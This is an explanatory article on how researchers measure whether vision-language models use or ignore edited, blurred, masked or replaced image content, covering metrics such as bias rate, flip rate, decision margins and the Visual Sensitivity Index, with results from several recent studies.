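# Do vision-language models respond to manipulated images or ignore them?

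## What does it mean for a model to ignore a manipulated image?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to read charts, describe photographs and answer questions about pictures. If someone edits a photograph of a dog to give it a fifth leg and asks a VLM how many legs the dog has, the VLM usually answers four. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked five commercial models questions like this. The models counted correctly on every unedited picture, but on only about 2% of the pictures of animals with an extra leg.

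The evidence broadly shows that VLMs use the images they receive, since their accuracy usually drops sharply when there is no image. But their answers often do not depend on the specific detail the question is about, especially when that detail is unusual.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, found that Qwen3-VL-8B sometimes responds to manipulated images and sometimes ignores them. On 200 test items, Zhang blurred either the region that mattered to the question or the whole picture, and compared the model's next-word probabilities before and after. Blurring the region left those probabilities almost unchanged on 41.5% of the items, compared with only 6% for blurring the whole picture.

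### From image to answer

A typical VLM has a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (July 2026) describes this as the standard design.

LLaVA, an early open VLM, is the simplest version to follow step by step. Liu, Li and colleagues built it from two existing networks (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023).

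The vision encoder turns the image into a set of vectors, which researchers call visual tokens. It does so by cutting the picture into small square patches and computing a vector for each. A projection then converts these vectors, $Z_v$, into vectors of the same length as the ones that stand for words inside the language model. In LLaVA the projection is a single matrix $W$ of trainable numbers:

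$$H_v = W Z_v$$

The language decoder, usually a pretrained language model, reads the projected visual tokens together with the question and writes the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

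$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L \mid \text{image},\text{question}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid \text{image},\text{question},x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

For the dog, the answer depends almost entirely on one factor in that product, the probability of the token that is either "4" or "5". Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "4" has a probability of 0.98 on the original photograph and "5" has 0.01, and that the extra leg shifts these to 0.70 and 0.28. The edit changes the probabilities considerably, but a model that outputs its most probable token still answers "4". Whether the model appears to have ignored the leg therefore depends on whether we look at its answers or its probabilities.

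The input to the decoder can be coarse. In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, and averaging over neighbouring patches reduces these to 256 visual tokens (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Each token therefore corresponds to a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so a thin leg may take up only a handful of tokens. The correspondence is loose because patches exchange information inside the encoder. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing without Looking* that deleting a visual token afterwards may therefore not fully delete what the corresponding part of the image depicted.

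Visual tokens have no special status in the decoder. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, places them in the decoder's context like the vectors for any other token. The decoder learns in training how much weight to give them, after it has already learned from text. Liu and colleagues first trained LLaVA's projection with the encoder and decoder frozen, then trained the decoder as well. Newer designs feed image features into the decoder at more points. Qwen3-VL keeps the three-part layout but also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the decoder (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*).

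### Three kinds of image change

Whether a model should change its answer depends on how the manipulation affects the evidence. The examples below are based on experiments with extra legs (Vo and colleagues), covered objects (Lan and colleagues), and small shifts and rotations (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026, *Same Answer, Different Representations*).

| Change to the image | Example | Response it calls for | If the answer stays the same |
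|---|---|---|---|
| An edit that changes the correct answer | A dog gains a fifth leg; the question is how many legs it has | The answer moves from "four" to "five" | A failure |
| Removal of the evidence | A black mask covers a baseball glove; the question is whether the picture contains one | Less certainty in "yes" | Depends on what evidence is left |
| A change that leaves the answer intact | The whole picture shifts or turns slightly; the question is unaffected | The same answer, with similar confidence | A virtue |

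A program that answered "four" to every question about a dog's legs would be right about all shifted and rotated photographs of ordinary dogs but wrong about every photograph of a five-legged dog. A score for stability is therefore of little use by itself. So is a score for readiness to change, because a program that changed its answer whenever an image was altered would react the same way to a fifth leg and a slight rotation.

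Real models fail in both directions. Wani and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a smaller relative of the model in Zhang's blurring experiment, with shifts, crops, rescaling, rotations and overlaid text, none of which altered the correct answer. The model's answer changed at least once on 37.6% of the images.

Manipulations that remove the evidence are the hardest to judge, because the model should become less confident but need not change its answer. If a black rectangle hides a dog's legs, "four" is still the best guess, and a careful person would give it too, adding that the legs are hidden. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* that an unchanged answer can be justified when enough evidence survives the damage. The mask over the baseball glove may leave the glove's outline visible, and it certainly leaves the player and the field.

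Chance complicates matters further. On a yes/no question, a model that guessed afresh after each change would repeat its earlier answer half the time.

Lan and colleagues encountered this ambiguity with POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is present in a picture. When they randomly deleted three quarters of the visual tokens, the accuracy of two of their models fell by only about 3%. They list three possible explanations: the remaining tokens may duplicate the lost ones, a coarse impression of the scene may be enough to answer the questions, or the models may be relying on patterns in language. Only the last explanation would mean that the models ignored the image.

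An experimenter can remove much of the ambiguity by replacing the object instead of covering it. If an unrelated object takes the place of the glove, the correct answer becomes "no", and a model that still answers "yes" is wrong, however confident it is. Lan and colleagues both covered and replaced objects, and the two operations need separate scores even though they affect the same part of the picture.

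### Priors, counterfactual images and grounding

In this literature, the prior answer is the one that general knowledge or the wording of the question suggests without looking at the image, such as "four" when the question is how many legs a dog has. It comes from a language prior, a tendency learned from text to favour some answers whatever the image shows. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses "textual priors" to cover both the question's phrasing and memorised knowledge of the world, but the two are worth separating. "How many legs does this animal have?" doesn't hint at an answer, so a model that favours "four" is drawing on knowledge about dogs. "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?", an example that Vo and colleagues take from earlier tests, already includes the expected size difference in its wording.

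A prior usually gives the right answer. For example, nearly every dog in a photograph has four legs. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model used the picture. Singla and colleagues observe that a high score mixes cases where the model took the answer from the image with cases where it could have produced the answer from the question alone.

The problem is older than today's VLMs. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, studied a leading dataset for visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering questions about images. They found that "tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and that answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. A system with no access to the images reached 48% accuracy overall, against 60% for the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge. Goyal and colleagues rebalanced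 the dataset by asking workers to find, for each question, a similar image with a different answer. The winning system, trained on the original dataset, fell to 54% on the rebalanced one. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, redistributed the rebalanced data so that the most common answers differed between training and testing. The same design, retrained on this split, dropped from 60% to 36%. These systems learned their priors largely from the dataset's own questions and answers, whereas a modern VLM may inherit them from the enormous body of text its decoder was trained on.

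Rebalancing with ordinary photographs had limits. For 22% of the questions, the workers could not find a suitable second image among the 24 candidates they saw. One example from Goyal and colleagues is "What color is the banana?", which needed a picture of a banana that was not yellow. Image editors and image generators can make the missing picture. A counterfactual image is an image edited so that the correct answer differs from the usual one, such as the five-legged dog. The prior answer is wrong for such an image, so a correct reply is much better evidence that the picture influenced the answer. Answering correctly about an edited picture is a different task from detecting the edit, so a model can count five legs without flagging the photograph as a fake.

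A model's answer is visually grounded when it depends on the image content that the question asks about. In *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) expect a well-grounded model to keep its answer as long as the input contains all the relevant objects, and to change its answer when only irrelevant objects remain. They require both because a model that ignored the image would also keep its answer. Requiring a change is sometimes stricter than the evidence warrants, as the dog with hidden legs shows, but it does rule out models that ignore the image.

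Grounding can fail even when the image has a strong influence, if the influence comes from the wrong part of it. Nor is grounding the same as being right, since a model may rely on the correct region and misread it. (Researchers also use "visual grounding" for the skill of locating a named object in a picture, which is how the Qwen Team use it.)

Saying that a model ignored an edit can mean two things. Visual insensitivity means that the answer, or the probabilities behind it, do not change when the relevant image content changes. Zhou and colleagues use "visual ignorance" more narrowly, for cases where the model represents the relevant evidence internally but does not use it to determine the answer. Establishing visual ignorance requires examining the model's internal vectors as well as its output, because a model shown an animal with an added fifth leg would answer "four" if either its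 encoder lost the leg or its decoder did not use it.

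## How is sensitivity to an image change measured?

Models that rely on the image to very different degrees can have the same accuracy on ordinary images, because the prior answer is usually correct for those images. For example, on a benchmark where general knowledge gives the right answer to 90% of the questions, a model that uses every image but misreads one in twenty would score 95%. A second model that uses the image for only half of the questions, reads those images perfectly and gives the prior answer to the rest would also score 95%. If someone edited every image so that the prior answer became wrong, the first model would still score about 95%, but the second would fall to about 50%.

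Whether a model relies on an image depends on how it would respond to a different one, so measuring reliance requires at least two versions of the input. Some measures compare only the model's final answers, while others compare the probabilities the model assigns to answers.

### Accuracy on original and edited images

Paired accuracy is the simplest measure. The experimenter asks the same question about an original picture and an edited one, and scores each reply against the correct answer for that picture. Vo and colleagues built the VLMBias benchmark for this purpose, covering animals, logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. The five models they tested (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1) made no mistakes on the original pictures but averaged 17.05% accuracy on the edited ones across all seven subjects.

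The unmodified pictures are used to check that the models know the subject, since a model that had never encountered the Adidas logo would have no expectation about its stripes. But a model can answer correctly about an unmodified logo by remembering the number of stripes instead of counting them. Low accuracy on the edited logos could therefore come from a strong prior or from poor counting.

Separate accuracy averages for original and edited pictures also don't show whether the model changed its answer within each pair. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 197 matched pairs from VLMBias. The model answered 138 of the originals correctly, but only 6 of the edited pictures. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it had the original right, it gave the same answer to the edited picture, so most of its mistakes on the edited pictures were repeats of its earlier answer.

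The bias rate looks for the same pattern using only the edited pictures. It is the share of answers on counterfactual images that match the prior answer. For $N$ images, with $\hat{y}_i$ the model's answer to image $i$ and $y_i^{\text{prior}}$ the prior answer:

$$\text{bias rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i^{\text{prior}}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Vo and colleagues found a mean bias rate of 75.70%, which leaves roughly 7% of the answers as other errors. If the models were simply poor at counting, their wrong answers would probably be more scattered.

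Still, a match with the prior answer does not prove that the prior produced it. Every edited animal in VLMBias gained one leg, so a model that counted the legs but missed one would also give the usual number. The flags are more informative because some gained a star or stripe and others lost one. A model that tends to undercount by one would give the prior answer only for the flags that gained one. On yes/no questions, the bias rate adds no information beyond accuracy, since the only possible wrong answer is the prior one.

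Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *V-FAT*, combined accuracy and resistance to the expected answer in a single number, the Visual Robustness Score (VRS). They sort answers into correct ones, "traps" and other errors, a trap being the wrong answer that general knowledge or a misleading prompt suggests. If $A$ is the share of correct answers and $T$ the share of traps, the score is the harmonic mean of $A$ and $1-T$:

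$$\text{VRS} = \frac{2A(1-T)}{A + (1-T)}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two components, so the score is high only when both are high. Suppose two models each answer 60% of the questions correctly. If all of one model's errors are traps, its $T$ is 0.40 and its VRS is 0.60. If a quarter of the other model's errors are traps, its $T$ is 0.10 and its VRS is 0.72.

When a question offers only the true answer and the trap, $1-T$ equals $A$, so the VRS equals accuracy. Even with more options, the two tend to move together. Between the Qwen2.5-VL models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 7 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 9 on open-ended ones, and the average VRS rose by a similar amount, 0.08. These figures do not support Wang and colleagues' claim that the VRS grows much more slowly than accuracy with model size.

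The VRS also gives full credit for a correct answer however the model reached it, although Wang and colleagues present the score as penalising biased answers even when they are correct. One part of V-FAT pairs an ordinary picture with a prompt that asserts something false about it. The answer a model would expect from prior knowledge is correct here, so a model could do well by ignoring both the picture and the prompt's false claim. This may partly explain why GPT-5.1 scored 83.11% on these multiple-choice questions, compared with 77.48% on unusual pictures with neutral questions.

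### Changed answers and changed margins

The flip rate ignores correctness altogether. It is the share of items whose top answer changes after an image change. With $\hat{y}(x_i)$ the answer to the original image and $\hat{y}(x_i')$ the answer to the changed one:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i') \neq \hat{y}(x_i)\right]$$

The flip rate can reveal changes that don't show up in accuracy. If ten answers go from wrong to right after an edit and ten others go from right to wrong, accuracy stays the same, but twenty answers have flipped. However, the flip rate doesn't measure whether answers changed in the right direction. On the five-legged dog, a switch from "four" to "six" counts the same as a switch from "four" to "five".

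Because the flip rate uses only the most probable answer, it also misses any change too small to put a different answer on top. The decision margin registers such changes. Lan and colleagues computed it for yes/no questions at the first token of the answer:

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$$

A margin of zero means that the two answers are equally probable, and a negative margin means that "no" leads. Zhou and colleagues used the same idea for counts, subtracting the score of the familiar number from the score of the number in the edited picture. They worked with logits, the raw scores $z$ that the decoder converts into probabilities, but this makes no difference to the result. The conversion subtracts the same constant from every logit, so the constant cancels:

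$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \log p_a - \log p_b = z_a - z_b$$

The change in the margin from the original picture to the edited one shows how far and in which direction the model's preference moved. In the previous section's invented example of a five-legged dog, the margin of "5" over "4" rose from log(0.01/0.98) = −4.59 to log(0.28/0.70) = −0.92. The model still answers "4", but its preference moved 3.67 units towards the correct answer.

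The experimenter has to name the two rival answers in advance, so the margin can miss a shift toward a third answer. If a blurred picture halves the probabilities of both "yes" and "no" and the rest goes to "unclear", the margin does not change. Margins are also hard to compare between models, because some models produce more extreme scores than others. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues switched to a correlation-like measure when they compared three models.

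### The Visual Sensitivity Index

The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI), which Zhang introduced, needs no named rivals. It compares the whole next-token distribution before and after the relevant part of the picture is blurred:

$$\text{VSI} = \text{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x, q)\,\|\,f(\cdot \mid x_{\text{blurred}}, q)\big)$$

Here $f(\cdot \mid x, q)$ is the set of probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens, given image $x$ and question $q$. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over tokens $v$:

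$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The measure is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Each term is weighted by $P(v)$, so tokens that were probable before the blur affect the result most.

Zhang's procedure for each item has five steps:

1. A parser extracts the main noun phrase from the question. "Is there a spoon in the image?" yields "spoon".
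2. Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts free text, searches the picture for that phrase and draws a box around the best match, provided its confidence reaches 0.3.
3. SAM (the Segment Anything Model) refines the box to a mask that follows the object's shape, and the procedure widens the mask by 4 pixels.
4. A Gaussian blur with a strength of 20 removes detail inside the mask.
5. The model receives the question with each version of the picture, and Zhang computes the divergence from the 50 most probable tokens in each run.

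Zhang counts an item as insensitive if its VSI is below 0.05. This cutoff is a convention, because the scores are spread continuously, with many near zero, and Zhang found no natural threshold. Lowering the cutoff to 0.01 would reduce the share of insensitive items for Qwen3-VL-8B from 41.5% to 24.5%. The strength of the blur matters less. When Zhang repeated the procedure at half and double the strength, in four combinations of model and benchmark, the items kept broadly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

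A worked example shows how the measures can disagree. Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no", and blurring the relevant region lowers the probability of "yes". The table uses invented numbers and natural logarithms.

| Probability of "yes", before → after | Top answer | VSI | Decision margin, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.90 | "yes" both times | 0.017 | 2.94 → 2.20 |
| 0.95 → 0.60 | "yes" both times | 0.33 | 2.94 → 0.41 |
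| 0.9999 → 0.999 | "yes" both times | 0.0007 | 9.21 → 6.91 |

For the top row, the calculation is:

$$0.95\,\log\frac{0.95}{0.90} + 0.05\,\log\frac{0.05}{0.10} \approx 0.051 - 0.035 \approx 0.017$$

The flip rate is the same for all three rows because the answer is always "yes". But a fall from 0.95 to 0.60 brings the probability of "yes" close to even, and both the VSI and the margin reflect this. A fall from 0.95 to 0.90 is much smaller, and the item would count as insensitive under the 0.05 cutoff.

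In the bottom row, the margin changes substantially but the VSI is small. When the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9999 to 0.999, the probability of "no" grows tenfold and the margin drops by 2.30, nearly as much as the 2.54 drop in the middle row. The VSI is only 0.0007 because almost all of the probability stays on "yes". A very confident model can therefore have a low VSI even when the blur removes much of its support for the answer. Whether the model is ignoring the image depends on whether we care about that support or about the practical chance of a different reply.

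Like the flip rate, the VSI does not show whether a change is for better or worse. It is positive whether the blur makes the model less sure of a right answer or of a wrong one. It can also rise when the answer's meaning stays the same, for instance if probability moves from "Yes" to "yes". It covers only the next token, so it does not measure changes later in a long explanation.

### Agreement across seven levels of blur

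When an experimenter compares answers at only one level of blur, some will match by coincidence. Zhou and colleagues therefore blurred the whole picture in seven steps, with kernels (the neighbourhoods over which the blur averages) from 3 to 61 pixels wide. They count an answer as invariant only if it is identical to the original answer at every step. If $A_1$ is the answer to the unblurred picture and $A_j$ the answer at version $j$, the indicator for agreement up to version $i$ is:

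$$C_i = \prod_{j=1}^{i} \mathbb{1}\left[A_j = A_1\right]$$

A single disagreement sets the product to zero from then on. In one of their examples, a multiple-choice question about drinks, the model answered A on the clear picture and after the two mildest blurs, then C, C, A, C and A as the blur increased. Comparing only the clear picture with the most blurred one would show no change, but the consecutive-agreement rule excludes the item from the fourth version onwards.

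If a model guessed independently each time on a yes/no question, the rule would cut its chance of matching the original answer from 1/2 for a single blur to $(1/2)^7$, or about 0.8%, for all seven. Real guesses are unlikely to be independent, since neighbouring versions of a picture look alike and the models in this test always gave their most probable answer. The rule filters out erratic guessing, but a model with a fixed habit can still pass. For example, a model that answered "yes" whenever a picture was unclear would pass all seven steps if it had also answered "yes" to the clear picture.

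Counting an answer as unchanged only if it matches the original at every blur step, rather than just under the strongest blur, considerably lowers the share of unchanged answers. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, averaged over twelve benchmarks, the share drops from 49.2% to 32.2%.

Zhou and colleagues also report the accuracy of the invariant answers. The set of invariant answers shrinks as the blur increases, so its accuracy can rise above the model's accuracy on the clear pictures simply because the items that dropped out were harder. High accuracy shows that the benchmark gives credit to answers that did not respond to the blur, not that the model became better at reading blurred pictures.

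### Accuracy without the image

Instead of damaging the picture, an experimenter can leave it out and express the accuracy without it as a share of the accuracy with it:

$$\text{no-image share} = \frac{A_{\text{without}}}{A_{\text{with}}}$$

The raw share can mislead because guessing earns points too. Lan and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.96 for Qwen3-VL-32B on POPE with the images and 0.50 without them. The share is 52%, which might suggest that half of the model's performance has nothing to do with vision. But a coin would also score 0.50 on POPE's yes/no questions. Subtracting the chance level $c$ from both figures gives a better comparison:

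$$\frac{A_{\text{without}} - c}{A_{\text{with}} - c} = \frac{0.50 - 0.50}{0.96 - 0.50} = 0$$

Even a corrected share depends on the questions as much as on the model. A model may be able to answer a question from its wording alone and still use the image when it has one. The ratio also compares two totals, and the questions a model answers correctly without images may not all be ones it answers correctly with them.

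### What can distort the results

All measures that target a region depend on finding the right one. If the detector outlines the wrong object, the blur removes something irrelevant, and a model that keeps its answer is behaving correctly. Questions about absent objects are a particular problem, because no region contains the evidence. POPE includes such questions, yet Zhang's detector returned a box for more than 97% of the POPE items, so it probably outlined some other object in many pictures that lacked the one in the question. Some of the low VSI scores on POPE may therefore result from irrelevant blurs rather than from models ignoring the image. Lan and colleagues avoided this problem by covering objects only in pictures that contained them.

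When the detector finds nothing, Zhang's procedure blurs the whole picture instead. This happened on about 19% of the items in HallusionBench, a benchmark with many questions about charts and diagrams. Blurring a whole picture usually affects the model much more than blurring part of it, so these items probably make the model look more sensitive to local detail than it is.

Masks introduce a different problem. A mask that follows an object's shape can leave its outline visible, while a solid rectangle hides the outline but also covers some of the surroundings. Lan and colleagues used both kinds of mask and found that the rectangle reduced "yes" answers more. This comparison alone cannot show whether the extra reduction came from the lost outline, the lost surroundings or both.

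The surroundings can also support the old answer, as the player and the field do for the baseball glove, and a second copy of the object may appear elsewhere in the picture. Blurring the chosen region removes fine detail but leaves broad areas of colour, so it is a weak test for a question about the colour of a large object. Replacing the object avoids many of these problems, but the result depends on the quality of the edit. Vo and colleagues had people review every generated image and reject those that were poor or debatable.

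Models sometimes fail to produce a usable answer. In Zhang's tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated a meaningless token on 333 of 500 POPE questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so on 141. Zhang excluded these items from the accuracy figures but kept them in the VSI analysis, which doesn't require a readable answer. If the meaningless token had most of the probability at the first step, blurring the image would barely change the probabilities, and the item would count as insensitive for reasons that have little to do with vision.

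Finally, the answer format affects the results. With four options, a model that guesses at random picks the prior answer a quarter of the time, even if it has no prior. Listing the expected answer as an option may also make a model more likely to choose it. Across the models in V-FAT, trap answers made up 31.91% of multiple-choice responses but 17.1% of open-ended ones, where other errors were far more common. Bias rates from the two formats are therefore not directly comparable. Open-ended answers also need a judge. Wang and colleagues used another language model, which can make mistakes. Lan and colleagues tried to reduce forced guessing by adding "unknown" as a third reply to yes/no questions, but most models rarely chose it, even when there was no image.

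## What happens when the relevant part of the image is blurred, covered or replaced?

VLMs often keep their answer when someone blurs or covers the part of a picture that the question is about. They change it more often, but not reliably, when that part is replaced with a different object. Lan and colleagues replaced objects in photographs and asked six open models whether the original object was there. The models still answered "yes" for 27% to 63% of the pictures.

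### Blurring the relevant region

Zhang applied the VSI procedure to six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters: two versions of LLaVA, two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL-8B and Idefics3-8B. The questions came from POPE, HallusionBench and MMVP, which asks about simple visual properties in pairs of pictures that a widely used vision encoder tends to confuse. Between 40% and 97% of the items fell below the cutoff of 0.05, depending on the model and the benchmark. Larger models were not clearly better, since Qwen2.5-VL-32B had at least as many insensitive items as the 7B version.

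The highest shares in that range are probably due to the test as much as the models. They usually came from HallusionBench, where blurring one region of a chart may leave the answer readable elsewhere. POPE usually had the lowest shares, averaging 42%.

The models do react to pictures. In Zhang's whole-picture check on Qwen3-VL-8B, the median VSI was 2.78, compared with 0.09 for the region blur. Covering patches of the picture left 42% of the items below the cutoff, almost the same share as blurring the region did, so the result does not depend on the traces of colour that a blur leaves.

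However, blurring the whole picture changes many more pixels than blurring only the relevant region, so it would have a larger effect even on a model that used every part equally. The check therefore shows that Qwen3-VL-8B uses images, but not that it neglects the relevant region. Blurring an irrelevant region of the same size would be a closer comparison.

Different models tended to be insensitive on the same items. Zhang ranked the items by VSI for each model and compared the rankings for all 15 pairs of models. The average rank correlation was 0.40, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical order. Pairs from the same family agreed more (0.51) than pairs from different families (0.37). Zhang concludes that insensitivity depends more on the items and on how developers train vision encoders than on the individual model.

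The blurred images themselves may explain part of this agreement. The detector chose the same regions for every model, so if it outlined the wrong object, the blur was irrelevant for all six. Agreement was highest on POPE (0.55, compared with 0.34 on MMVP and 0.32 on HallusionBench). About half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, so they have no correct region to blur, and models that rightly kept their answers would agree with one another.

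### Are insensitive answers more often wrong?

Results are mixed on whether models make more errors on items with a low VSI, as we might expect if a low VSI means that the model ignored the evidence. For Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE, the error rate was 10.5% in the least sensitive fifth of items and zero in the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP the relation reversed, with 15% errors in the least sensitive fifth and 25% in the most sensitive.

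These rates match 2 errors in 19 items on POPE, and 3 and 5 errors in 20 on MMVP, so the reversal could be due to just two answers. Averaged over all six models, the error rate of the least sensitive fifth was about 1.7 times that of the most sensitive fifth on POPE, and about the same on MMVP.

AUROC uses all the items instead of only the two extremes. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a lower VSI than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For the region blur, Zhang's values run from 0.42 to 0.59 across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, and half are below 0.5. On these three benchmarks, the fact that a region blur left an answer unaffected is therefore very weak evidence of whether the answer was right. The model's own confidence was the best predictor of error in 10 of the 18 combinations.

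One reason may be that two effects oppose each other. A model that ignores the picture and relies on a prior will be wrong whenever the prior is, which links errors to a low VSI. But an unsure model makes more mistakes and has probabilities that shift easily, so errors also go with a high VSI. The second effect could cancel or outweigh the first where hard visual questions dominate, as on MMVP.

The link was much stronger for Qwen2.5-VL-32B on the mathematics and science items of MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.87. These figures come from only 34 and 46 items, and from blurring the whole picture, because the detector was unreliable on diagrams. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older and weaker model, the mathematics figure was 0.29, so its wrong answers tended to be more sensitive than its right ones. Zhang suggests that the weaker model's errors there came mainly from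 poor reasoning, which a test of visual sensitivity would not detect.

The most worrying cases are confident wrong answers that do not depend on the picture. For most models, 25% to 30% of the least sensitive fifth of HallusionBench items had wrong answers with above-median confidence, compared with only 5% to 15% on POPE. On eleven items across the three benchmarks, three models all gave confident wrong answers, and the item was among the least sensitive for each. In some of these, all three models denied that a clearly visible object was present.

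### Deleting tokens and covering objects

In the token-deletion experiment, removing three quarters of the image tokens lowered the POPE scores of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B by only about 3 points. Lan and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens missing than with all of them. At first, these results seem to be strong evidence that models barely need the picture.

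Blacking out the same share of the picture had a much larger effect. When the researchers blacked out the top half and the bottom-left quarter, LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 94% to 76% and Qwen3-VL-4B from 95% to 77%, a loss of 18 points compared with 3 when a random quarter of the tokens was kept. Tokens kept at random come from across the whole scene, so most large objects keep some of theirs, and the encoder has already spread information between patches. Black paint removes whole objects before the image reaches the encoder. The contrast suggests that duplication among the visual tokens explains much of why removing them had so little effect.

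The accuracy that remained on the blackened pictures can be explained without assuming that the model guessed from language alone. In a version of the test that also allowed "unknown", LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 78%. It answered "yes" for 61% of the objects that were in the original picture and correctly denied 95% of those that were not. Someone who could see only the bottom-right quarter would answer similarly, affirming what was visible or strongly implied and denying the rest.

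Lan and colleagues tested whether models depend on a specific object by applying their shaped and rectangular masks to the images for POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes". Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" for 96% of the original images, 90% of those with the shaped mask and 74% of those with the rectangular mask. Across all seven models, the share of "yes" answers ranged from 67% to 94% with the shaped mask and from 44% to 84% with the rectangular mask.

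The effect also depended on the questions. On MME, a broader benchmark of yes/no questions, the rectangle cut the same model's "yes" answers from 83% to 28%.

The decision margins give a rough idea of how much the object, its outline and the rest of the scene each contributed to a "yes". Lan and colleagues report one set of averages for 149 questions about objects that were present. The margin of "yes" over "no" was 4.56 on the original pictures, 2.20 with the shaped mask, 1.14 with the rectangle and −0.14 with no usable picture. The total contribution of the picture, 4.70, then splits into three parts:

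$$4.56-(-0.14)=\underbrace{2.36}_{\text{object's pixels}}+\underbrace{1.06}_{\text{outline and nearby area}}+\underbrace{1.28}_{\text{rest of the scene}}$$

By this measure, about half of the support for "yes" came from the object itself and half from its outline and surroundings. The split is approximate, because the effects of different kinds of evidence don't necessarily add up and the black patch itself may affect the model. Still, a model can lose real evidence without changing its answer, because a margin of 4.56 makes "yes" about 96 times as probable as "no", and a margin of 2.20 still makes it nine times as probable. The shaped mask lowered the margin on 86% of the questions, usually without changing the answer.

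When Lan and colleagues offered "unknown" as a third option, how often models chose it depended more on the type of damage than on how much evidence was missing. Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" for 81% of pictures with heavy random noise, but for only 5% of pictures that were three-quarters black and none that were entirely black. Gemma-3-12B's rates were similar, at 78%, 9% and 0%. Molmo-7B chose it for 16% of the noisy pictures, and the other four models almost never did.

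The models mostly answered "no" instead of "unknown". With three quarters of the picture blacked out, they answered "no" for between 18% and 42% of the objects that had been there. That answer is defensible if "Is there a spoon in the image?" means "Can you see one?", but a poor one if the question is about what was covered. The low use of "unknown" is therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence than it first appears.

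### Blurring the whole picture in steps

Zhou and colleagues tested how much blur it takes to change three models' answers, using seven levels of blur on images from twelve benchmarks. At the strongest level, they say, the outlines of objects are indistinguishable. Yet on average, 32% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers, 29% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's and 48% of LLaVA-v1.6-7B's stayed the same at every level.

LLaVA's answers were the most stable, and its accuracy fell the least, by 12 points compared with 23 and 28 for the Qwen models. These results don't show that LLaVA reads blurred pictures better, because its accuracy on clear pictures was lower to begin with (55%, against 65% and 68%). Zhou and colleagues note that its stability may be a sign that it is less sensitive.

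By the last step, the blur had removed nearly everything the models could use. Across all 42,078 questions, their answers to the most blurred pictures matched their original answers 43% to 54% of the time, close to the 44% to 47% with no picture. So the models may have given many of the answers that stayed the same through every step even if they had seen only the question.

On RePOPE, a version of POPE with corrected labels, blurring the images lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 56.8%. About half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct at the strongest blur, when objects had lost their outlines. This looks like evidence that the model didn't need the images to answer those questions.

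But a much simpler habit would give nearly the same numbers. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a test has 50 questions about objects that are present and 50 about objects that are absent. On clear pictures, a model correctly affirms 46 of the present objects and correctly denies 47 of the absent ones, for an accuracy of 93%. It has answered "no" 51 times, counting the 4 present objects it missed. Now suppose that it answers "no" whenever it cannot make anything out:

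| | Clear pictures | Strongest blur |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 49 | 0 |
| "No" answers | 51 | 100 |
| Overall accuracy | 93% | 50% |
| Answers unchanged from the clear picture | – | 51 |
| Accuracy of those unchanged answers | – | 47 of 51, or 92% |

This model used the clear pictures very well. The answers that didn't change were already "no", and most of them were right.

Six of the seven models that Lan and colleagues tested had this habit. When shown a completely black picture, they almost never answered "yes" to a POPE question. The blur experiment used different models, so checking whether they did the same would require counting the "yes" and "no" answers in the half of the answers that did not change. If nearly all are "no", the RePOPE result mainly shows that a question about an absent object cannot distinguish a model that can see there is no spoon from one that cannot see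 anything in the image.

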